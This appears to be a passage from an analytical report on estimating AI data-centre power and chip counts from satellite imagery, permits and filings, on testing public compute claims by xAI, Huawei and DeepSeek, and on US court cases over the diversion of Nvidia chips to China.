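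The substations at Colossus allowed a closer estimate. The local utility had published a satellite image labelling two of them with their capacities, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third, which appeared later, was about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so an analyst could infer a similar capacity. The utility's announcement of another 150 megawatts for the site supports that inference.

All these figures describe capacity. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of it, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance.

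### Misread fans, hidden cooling and unknown tenants

Epoch AI mistook rows of large fans at Fairwater for cooling towers, and its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for one building of that size. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which blow air over a sealed circuit. Each fan in a cooling tower can remove much more heat because the tower evaporates water.

The size of the mistake can be reconstructed from the number of fans. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* reports that Fairwater has 172, each 20 feet across. If 14 towers at Omaha remove 210.5 megawatts, each fan there accounts for 7.5 megawatts. After adjusting for Fairwater's slightly larger fans, 172 would remove about 1.6 gigawatts, close to the mistaken result. If seven towers had removed the 210.5 megawatts, the same calculation would give over 3 gigawatts, which is further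 reason to think the Omaha figure covers both buildings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the building at 369 megawatts of IT power, or about 2.1 megawatts per fan. Epoch AI noticed the error because the result was absurd, whereas a result that was off by 30% would have looked normal.

Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these sites, so for now measuring them requires other evidence, such as permits. Amazon may find the design harder to keep as chips draw more power in less space.

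Not all the computing equipment in a data centre runs AI. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, have more than 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, of which about 500 megawatts is for AI. An analyst who assumed the whole gigawatt powered AI chips would estimate about twice as many chips as the sites have.

A building's appearance seldom identifies the tenant. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* notes two new buildings on the campus that may or may not be for Microsoft. AI developers often keep secret which of a cloud provider's data centres they rent and how much of each.

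### What each source shows, and when

The sources differ in what they reveal and in how early they reveal it.

| Source | What it shows | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free satellite images (10 m per pixel) | Cleared land, new buildings, roofs | Frequently, from the start of work | Cooling units and generators are too small to make out |
| Commercial satellite images (30–50 cm) | Substations, generators and cooling units; at 30 cm or finer, individual fans | Once equipment is outside | Cost, cloud, no view indoors |
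| Drone and aircraft photographs | Exact type of cooling and power equipment | On the day of the flight | Need access to the airspace |
| Thermal images | Heat from buildings and equipment | Once the site is running | Few satellites with enough detail |
| Air-quality permits | Number and size of generators and turbines, often the address, owner and site plan | Often before construction | Plans change, and many places publish nothing |
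| Grid filings | Power requested for a site or region | Often years ahead | Much of it may never be built |

Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a single recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars. Researchers therefore often use free images to follow construction and buy detailed ones when there is equipment to count.

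The Federation used this method to follow a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, said on 15 October 2024 that construction had begun, and a free image from the previous day shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", according to the guide.

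Aircraft and drones can fly when and where an analyst needs them. In the spring of 2025, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where the Federation says xAI had permission for 15. Thermal cameras help show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax, which sells such monitoring, flew one over Fairwater in August 2026 to check this. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres.

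Permits are the best guide to what will be built next. In July 2026, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's notice *Westwood Solutions LLC* proposed allowing 24 more cooling towers and 76 more large generators at Omaha. In May, the land for the next two buildings was still empty. Two more buildings like the first pair would need about that many generators, but 24 towers would be 12 per building rather than seven. Google may be planning for more heat in each building, or the notice may cover other buildings.

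Estimating a site's power capacity from its backup generators can also give too low a figure. Many operators install enough to run the whole site, but this is becoming less common at the largest ones. *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* describes a permit application for the Goodnight campus in Texas, with 933 megawatts of gas turbines and only 519 megawatts of diesel backup, so an estimate based on the diesel generators alone would be far too low.

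Some permits are never made public, or are published too late to help. Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid* that Ohio can approve on-site power plants within 45 days, without public notice or a hearing. Rules vary even more between countries, so analysts studying sites in Southeast Asia or China may have to rely more on images.

Grid filings give the earliest warning, but a large share of the projects in them may never be built. By November 2025, according to Thomas, developers had asked the Texas grid operator to connect about 226 gigawatts of large new loads, almost four times the figure at the end of 2024. In Wisconsin, the regional grid operator was planning for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026. The one Fairwater building operating there has a quarter of that in IT power.

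Plans can also change during construction. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that Fairwater would have four buildings and use 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, though Epoch AI warned that the estimate was more speculative than most. By May 2026 workers were regrading the land for a different layout, and Epoch AI now expects 11 buildings with 2.26 gigawatts of IT power in spring 2028. Its short-range forecast was more accurate. In November 2025 it expected the first phase to open in March 2026, and Microsoft says that phase opened on 16 April.

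### Automated searches and small sites

Software that could recognise data centres in free images could be used to search whole countries for them. The Federation of American Scientists considers this "primarily conceptual" for now, but researchers have begun work on it. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton et al., 2026) tested seven image-recognition models on 18,756 satellite images of infrastructure from all seven continents. Each image covers 600 by 600 metres at 10 metres per pixel. The models had to identify the type of facility at the centre of each image, and the paper gives results for ten types, including airports, power plants and data centres.

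The best model had an F1 score of 77.6% on data centres, though its developers had trained it on ordinary web photographs rather than satellite images. F1 combines the share of the model's "data centre" answers that were right with the share of actual data centres it found. The model scored only 38.8% on transmission substations, partly because they look almost the same as distribution substations at this resolution. Some of the dataset's labels, which came from the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, may also be wrong.

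Sorting known facilities is much easier than searching open country, where almost every image contains no data centre. Covering the land area of the United States would take about 25 million images of this size. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have 250,000 false alarms to check.

Small sites are even harder to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten examined the results of a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish a minimum detectable size, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller ones. But small sites would probably still be hard to recognise, because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. At 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, a data centre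 typically needs large cooling equipment that is unusual on so small a building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 megawatt, air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels are enough. A site with 100 H100e fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

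## Testing a public claim about a data centre or a chip fleet

Companies and governments often announce the size of a data centre long before it computes anything. "A one-gigawatt cluster is online" could describe a planned campus, a finished building, a connected power supply or chips in use. An analyst has to find out which, because each leaves different evidence.

### From announcement to operation

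| Stage | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Company statements, official ceremonies | Whether anyone will build it |
| Permitted | Air-quality, water and building permits | Whether the plans will change |
| Built | Roof, cooling units and generators in place, no cranes | Whether it has power |
| Powered | Connected substation, gas turbines or batteries | Whether there are servers inside |
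| Fitted with chips | Company disclosures, chip sales | Type and number of chips |
| Running | Moving fans, vapour, heat, parked cars | How many chips are working, and for whom |

Large sites usually go through these stages one building at a time, so different parts of a campus can be at different stages on the same day.

Cooling and power equipment are more useful for refuting a claim than for proving one, because a site cannot run more computers than it can cool and power. At Colossus 1, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, Cleanview counts 300 megawatts of grid power and about 198 megawatts of gas turbines. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives the site's IT power as 340 megawatts, which the total of about 498 megawatts could support even at a peak PUE of 1.4. These power figures would rule out a claim that the site runs a gigawatt of chips, but they don't prove that it runs 340 megawatts.

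Installing chips in a building leaves almost no trace outside, so analysts usually infer it from chip sales and from signs that the building is running. The most useful sign is fan motion. Many satellite cameras record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan blade appears in the image as coloured copies in slightly different places.

Vapour over a cooling tower is also good evidence that the tower is working. A lack of vapour is weaker evidence of inactivity, because vapour is harder to see in warm air and dry cooling systems produce none. Parked cars are even weaker evidence of activity, since they may belong to builders.

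Waste heat from a data centre can be measurable outside the site. Researchers at Arizona State University found that air downwind of data centres around Phoenix was on average 0.7–0.9°C warmer than air upwind, with the effect extending up to about 540 metres, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. Such readings could help show that a site is active, but wind and nearby buildings would make it hard to estimate its power use from them.

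### Huawei's Horinger site, building by building

Huawei's campus in the Horinger New Area, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of three-storey buildings. It excludes the North Zone because that zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two, which makes powerful AI chips unlikely there.

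Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives a timeline for the remaining buildings. The power and computing figures are totals for the site.

| Date | Evidence | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 complete, some fans moving | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 5 March 2026 | Vapour over Building 1; a crane and no vapour over Building 4 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 complete, some fans moving, cars parked in front | 87 MW | 41,000 |
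| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 complete, some fans moving | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| 22 December 2026 (forecast) | Completion filing for Building 2 in September | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 under construction in August 2026 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The first four dates are when satellite images were taken, so the buildings may have started operating earlier. Building 1 was structurally complete on 24 February 2025 and its fans were moving on 11 June, so it could have started operating at any time in those three and a half months.

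Building 4 shows why it helps to check several signs. Its cooling towers were in place in March 2026, and an analyst using only the cooling model would have added its 45 megawatts. Epoch AI waited for the May image instead, because of the crane and the lack of vapour.

### Occupancy, chips and fit-out time

The 170 megawatts for August 2026 is not a direct result of the cooling model. Cottier and Bye report that the model gives 286 megawatts for Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5, whereas the timeline gives them only 216. The difference comes from an assumption that racks are 76% full, which is the reported occupancy rate for the whole Horinger New Area:

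286 MW × 0.76 ≈ 217 MW

Outside observers cannot see whether Huawei's own racks are 76% full. If the three running buildings were full, they would have about 224 megawatts and 107,000 H100 equivalents, compared with about 53,000 if they were half full. Observers cannot tell how full the buildings are from moving fans, since a half-empty building also needs cooling.

The estimate of the cooling equipment's capacity is better supported. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI compared its figure of 286 megawatts with estimates of 304 megawatts from the substation and 230 megawatts from the backup generators. Those two estimates don't depend on counting fans, but they can't be used to tell how full the racks are.

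Cottier and Bye also infer the number and models of the chips. They assume that Huawei's chips go into service four months after their sale, and that the racks hold the models Huawei was selling at the time. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, which matches the occupancy rate only by coincidence.

Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so the site would need only about an eighth of them. The estimate is therefore possible, but so are 50,000 or 150,000 chips. This is why the 90% interval for the site's computing power is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The chips also may not all run AI. Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models, but the campus probably serves various customers.

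For Building 2, the evidence ends with a local government notice of a "completion acceptance filing" in about September 2026. Epoch AI takes this to mean that the structure was finished and adds three months for installing the servers. The other buildings suggest how reliable that is:

- Building 1 took less than four months from structural completion to moving fans.
- Building 5 was almost complete on 12 May 2026 and was running by 18 August, just over three months later.
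- Building 4 lacked only several cooling towers in February 2025, but it took almost 15 months to start.

Three months is therefore reasonable if all the equipment arrives on time, but a shortage could delay the opening by a year.

The forecast for Building 6 needs more assumptions. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 chips of Huawei's new Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI assumes the chips will be the 950DT model and the racks will again be 76% full. It bases the opening date on how long earlier buildings took at Horinger and at another Huawei campus, in Wuhu. An unconfirmed report that Horinger could grow to 50 buildings does not affect the forecast.

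### Horinger and Colossus 2

Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data centre, is the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts it at 946 megawatts of IT power and 1.11 million H100e in June 2026. That is 5.6 times Horinger's power in August but about 14 times its computing power, because Nvidia's newest chips do more computing per watt. Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kilowatts for each H100e, compared with about 2.1 at Horinger. Comparing the sites by megawatts alone would therefore overstate Horinger's computing power relative to Colossus 2.

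Horinger has 3% of Colossus 2's computing power at the low end of its estimated range and 13% at the high end, so the wide range hardly affects the ranking. The capital cost estimates, $6.4 billion for Horinger and $35.8 billion for Colossus 2, add no evidence because Epoch AI calculates them from the same megawatt figures, at about $38 million per megawatt.

### Was Colossus 2 a gigawatt cluster in January 2026?

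On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational. He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and said it would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. Two days later Epoch AI replied that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter, and would probably not reach a gigawatt until May. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported both posts and put the site's cooling capacity at 350 megawatts.

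A satellite image from 13 January, four days before Musk's post, supports Epoch AI's assessment. One array of large fans was almost complete and two more appeared to be under construction. Even if the cooling model was wrong by a factor of two, the site could have cooled only 700 megawatts.

Later disclosures suggest that the computers needed even less. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026 and described the clusters in a filing for its stock-market listing. The first had about 110,000 chips and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI reads this as the power of the AI servers and adds its usual 14% for other computing equipment:

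| Date | Server power | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 210 MW | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | 210 + 220 = 430 MW | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | at least 830 MW | 946 MW |

At a peak PUE of 1.4, 239 megawatts of IT power comes to only 335 megawatts including cooling and other overheads, well short of the gigawatt Musk claimed in January. The 550,000 planned chips would have needed about 1.05 gigawatts for their servers alone, so his figure fits the planned cluster much better than the one that was running.

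The site probably reached a gigawatt of total facility power between April and June, close to Epoch AI's forecast. But the June figure relies heavily on SpaceX's own description of its next expansion. Epoch AI's calculations support about 850 megawatts of IT power based on the cooling equipment and about 900 based on the power equipment, slightly less than the 946 it published. Epoch AI now expects the site to reach 1.5 gigawatts in February 2027, ten months later than Musk promised.

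Epoch AI had also been too optimistic. In November 2025 it forecast that the site would pass a gigawatt of facility power in February 2026. Its error was similar in size to Musk's, but Musk had described the cluster as already running.

In June 2026 SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) repeated that the company had been first to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* cites the filing's figure of about 1.0 gigawatt for the two Colossus sites combined. That total is plausible for the spring of 2026, when the sites had between 830 and 1,290 megawatts of IT power, but in January they would have had only about 580 megawatts. A combined total also does not show that either site is a gigawatt cluster.

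### Claims without an address

These checks need a location, but a claim can still be roughly tested against chip supply without one. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* describes Chinese AI developer Z.ai's gigawatt site, but its source did not disclose where the site is. The Huawei Ascend chips at Horinger need about 1.5 kilowatts each, including overheads, so a gigawatt of IT power would run roughly 660,000 of them. That is equal to about 80% of the roughly 812,000 AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025.

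Z.ai could also have used other Chinese chips, so this does not refute the claim. But unless Z.ai received an extraordinary share of China's chip output, the gigawatt figure more likely refers to what the site could eventually hold.

### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek presents a harder problem, because the dispute is over a company's whole fleet rather than one site. It began with the paper on its V3 model, released in December 2024. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with links slow enough for the 2022 export controls. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the training took 2.788 million chip-hours:

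2,788,000 hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

The paper describes one training run, so it gives a minimum size for the fleet. DeepSeek could have had many more chips for experiments, other models and serving users. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had over 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, by mid-2022.

In early 2025 SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, wrote that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. It listed at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. The H800 has the same peak arithmetic as the H100, so the total in H100e is much smaller:

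10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500 H100e

Only the H100s would necessarily point to a breach of export controls, because Nvidia was allowed to sell the other two chips to China for a time. CSIS notes that DeepSeek would have reason to conceal any H100s. It also cites the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that many of V3's design features make sense for chips with slow links. That is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s for V3, but it could still have kept H100s for other work. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained its next model, R1, on H100s.

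A new figure for DeepSeek's computing power emerged in July 2026, in a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors on 20 May. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently said that it had the equivalent of about 20,000 "H" chips. Zhang (2026), in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, adds that most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months.

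The transcript of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors is weak evidence. Huxiu published it in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), warning that speech-recognition software had produced the text, AI had edited it and figures might be wrong. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and Huxiu had not checked the recording.

The 20,000 figure is close to SemiAnalysis' estimate of 24,500 H100e, but if most of the hardware arrived in the spring of 2026, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100e before then. In that case, at least one of the two accounts is wrong, unless SemiAnalysis counted chips that High-Flyer kept for itself or Liang's "H" meant something other than an H100.

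Liang also reportedly said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, that would be 10,000 H100e. It is unclear whether the 20,000 includes these chips, and they may not have been delivered. OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* notes that Liang did not specify the chip model, and that Huawei planned to release the training version of its 950 chip only in the last quarter of 2026.

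Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, tested the figure of 16,000 Huawei chips against DeepSeek's traffic. He estimates from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that paying customers use 3–10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. The chips could realistically process 11–17 trillion a day if most requests went to DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, or 3.1–4.8 trillion if all went to the larger one. They could therefore plausibly handle the paid traffic, but this does not show that they do, since a fleet of Nvidia chips could handle it too. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had earlier reported that most of DeepSeek's tokens still came from Western chips.

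DeepSeek's work with Huawei on V4 also doesn't show which chips trained the model. Reuters reported that Huawei's Ascend chips had done some of the training, but Cunningham notes that this could mean later, less demanding stages.

Satellite images are little help in testing these claims. A fleet of 20,000 H100s needs about 29 megawatts, and Cunningham estimates that the 16,000 Huawei chips need about 23 megawatts. Either fleet would fit easily in one building at Horinger, and an image would not show that DeepSeek was the tenant. Invoices, serial numbers or rental contracts would be much stronger evidence.

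Developers can make such claims easier to test by publishing more about their training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses about 48 billion of its parameters, the numbers it adjusts in training, for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. By a standard approximation, the work required was:

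6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 910Bs could complete Meituan's training run in about 33 days. He infers the chip type from Meituan's remark that its chips had less memory than an H800. This fits the 910B but rules out the 910C, which has more. The account is consistent, but Meituan did not disclose how long the training took or how efficiently the chips ran, so outsiders cannot confirm the number of chips.

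### A checklist for capacity claims

1. Find out what the number measures: chips, IT power or facility power, at one site or several, now or in future.
2. Find the address and the last image taken before the claim. If there is no address, compare the claim with the supply of chips.
3. Work out how much the site could cool and how much power it could get. The smaller figure limits what it could run, even if the company has bought more chips.
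4. Look for at least two signs of operation, and do not take them as proof that the building is full.
5. List the assumptions, such as occupancy, chip type and fit-out time, and recalculate with less favourable values.
6. Trace each confirming source back to its origin, since two estimates may both rest on the same company statement.
7. For a fleet, check whether the figure covers one training run, all the chips the company owns, or rented chips as well.

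## How restricted chips are diverted: the record from courts and customs

Outsiders rarely see a chip buyer's invoices, packing lists or messages, and when they do, it is usually because of a criminal case. By 1 December 2026, five US cases of alleged chip diversion had 14 defendants in total, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The cases had led to some guilty pleas and judgments, and to one ruling that excluded key evidence, but much of what prosecutors describe remains an allegation. Trade and procurement records show other, mostly smaller, transactions that no court has examined.

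### Where sellers lose sight of the buyer

An AI chip can change hands four times before anyone switches it on. Avellar and Grunewald identify the main types of company involved, and each type lacks different information about these transfers.

| Seller | Usual customers | What the seller may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, such as Nvidia | Server builders, distributors, some end customers | Who buys the finished servers |
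| Server builder, such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE | End customers, distributors | Whether the customer will keep the servers |
| Distributor, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro or Arrow Electronics | Resellers | Who the resellers' customers are |
| Reseller, often a small firm | End customers | Whether the customer is buying for someone else |

Distributors rarely deal with end customers, so they may have only the reseller's word for who will use the chips. A server builder that sells directly to its customers avoids that problem, but it may still not know where the servers will be a month after delivery.

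Every shipment also produces paperwork. Besides the export filing that BIS can see, an air waybill or bill of lading describes the contents and names the parties, and the recipient's warehouse should record what arrived. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing these documents for a random sample of chips. This could expose a wrong quantity or address but would miss forgeries that agree with each other, so they expect it to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. The US filing also covers only the export from the United States. If someone later sends the same server from Malaysia to China, the paperwork for that trip is in another country's records.

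### What US law expects sellers to know

US export law applies to foreign resellers even if no American takes part in the sale, and BIS can fine them on its own authority. The Justice Department has to obtain an indictment to put someone on trial, and extradition if the person is abroad.

The "knowledge" that makes an original seller liable for a later diversion includes awareness of a high probability that it will occur. The authorities can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregarded the facts or wilfully avoided learning them. A sales manager who strongly suspects that a buyer will forward servers to China, and therefore avoids asking, may already have knowledge in the legal sense.

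Red flags are circumstances that should make a seller suspicious. BIS's guidance to exporters gives examples, including these:

- The product does not fit the buyer's line of business.
- The buyer has little or no business background.
- The buyer declines routine installation, training or maintenance.
- The order gives a freight-forwarding company as the final destination.

A red flag does not prove a violation, but if the seller's inquiries don't resolve the concern, the seller should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS in a licence application.

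These rules work best when the seller deals directly with the suspicious buyer. Nvidia may never hear of a small reseller's customer, let alone notice that the customer has no data centre. The rules also depend on a company's salespeople wanting to know the truth, and prosecutors say that in the largest case to date they did not.

### False end-user papers and a pass-through company: Super Micro

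In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw had co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company order servers from Super Micro and claim to be the end user. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to that company. A logistics firm repackaged them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to export them there.

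According to prosecutors, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The Justice Department's announcement gives no total for the whole period, so if the allegations are true, the value of the diverted servers was between $510 million and $2.5 billion. News reports often use only the larger figure. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), for example, describes a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion of servers. This is a fair summary of the alleged plan, but it does not establish that all those servers reached China.

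The shipments in those weeks may have been rushed to beat a worldwide licence requirement due to take effect in May 2025. The Trump administration announced only days before that date that it would not enforce the requirement.

The false papers appear to have worked, since Super Micro approved the orders. The evidence prosecutors cite comes mostly from the conspirators' own conduct. They allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to keep Super Micro's compliance team from finding out. A surveillance camera also filmed Sun preparing dummy servers for a US government inspection.

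Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes, and his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027.

Sun's plea does not establish the guilt of the other two. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large. The Tom's Hardware article *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that Liaw's trial was expected to begin on 2 November 2026, but EconoTimes later gave his court date as 3 May 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

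The servers' final recipients are less certain than their route. According to Tom's Hardware, Company-1 was based in Thailand and the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving any banned Nvidia hardware. The Justice Department did not name either company in its announcement.

### Transit through Malaysia and Singapore: Earthmade

On 1 October 2026, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owned the Los Angeles-area technology company Earthmade Computer, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 he told US manufacturers that the servers were for users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Exporters did not need a licence to send them there. Freight forwarders then allegedly took them on to China.

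According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), Lui ordered 27 servers with H100 chips from a US manufacturer for about $7.6 million. A packing list recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. The packing list alone was consistent with a lawful sale, and only the email indicated otherwise.

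In 2024 Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Such companies normally earn money by moving other people's goods, so their large payments for servers also raise the question of who the real buyer was.

The order also gives an idea of the scale. It works out at about $281,000 per server:

$300 million ÷ $281,000 ≈ 1,070 servers

At eight chips each, that would be about 8,500 H100s. The real number would differ, since prosecutors say Lui also exported A100s.

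An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the servers to the Chinese government, which would make the case more serious than a sale to a private company. Lui faces charges, still unproven, of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reported that prosecutors wanted the court to hold him without bail.

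### Buyers inside the United States: Janford and Hao Global

A diverted chip may first go to an American buyer. The supplier then makes a domestic sale and has no foreign destination to check.

In November 2025 the Justice Department charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, over exports involving Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida (Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). One of them ran a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips, according to Fortune's (2025) report on the indictment. He allegedly supplied Janford with A100, H100 and H200 chips and ten HPE supercomputers, which the group sent or tried to send to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

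Janford's name identified it as a real estate business, which would rarely need supercomputers, and that alone should have raised questions. Prosecutors also say the company had never completed a property deal. It therefore matched two of BIS's red flags, but these are of little use if the seller is part of the scheme. Investigators also had a trail of wire transfers from China, which Tom's Hardware puts at $3.89 million, about half the price of Earthmade's 27-server order.

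In a larger case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Department of Justice says that between October 2024 and May 2025 Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The figure includes failed attempts, so less may have reached China. Two other men charged in the case, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

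Prosecutors in Houston also allege that workers at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a brand that does not exist. Searching shipping records for Nvidia's name may miss the relabeled products, but investigators who look up the false brand can discover that it has no real manufacturer.

The Justice Department announced the Hao Global case in December 2025, on the same day that President Trump relaxed the policy on H200 sales. The policy change did not legalize the earlier unlicensed shipments.

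### Shipping records and university contracts

Some diverted chips appear in records that researchers can search without a warrant. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Southeast Asian trade data, Chinese government records and corporate data. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is slightly less than Earthmade paid for one H100 server.

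The count includes only shipments whose records explicitly mentioned the chips, so it would miss a server described as ordinary computer equipment or shipped in a box with false labels. The total is less than 3% of the $510 million in the Super Micro case, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips.

C4ADS also found, from public procurement records, that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of multimillion-dollar contracts with companies that had no credentials to sell them. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Such sales are legal in China, so buyers there have less reason to hide them than exporters do.

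A contract shows that a university bought a chip, but not when or how the chip entered the country. Some models were legal to export to China before the controls of 2022 and 2023, so a supplier could be selling stock imported legally before then. C4ADS therefore says that chips "likely" reach Chinese users through the routes it found. A serial number would be better evidence, because the maker could look up when it sold the chip and to whom.

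Licensed sales will make a chip's model name weaker evidence of diversion. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures cited in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, the US approved almost 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. An H200 in a Chinese laboratory used to be strong evidence of diversion, but now it could be one of the approved chips.

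### Taiwan's indictments

Taiwanese prosecutors searched Super Micro's local offices in the summer of 2026. They were investigating four employees for falsifying documents and breach of trust, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Taiwan detains super micro workers in China smuggling probe* (2026). A court ordered two of them detained and released the other two on bail. Authorities also detained a manager at Albatron, a distributor of Super Micro's servers. Super Micro put its four employees on leave and said the company was not a target and had been helping the investigators for months.

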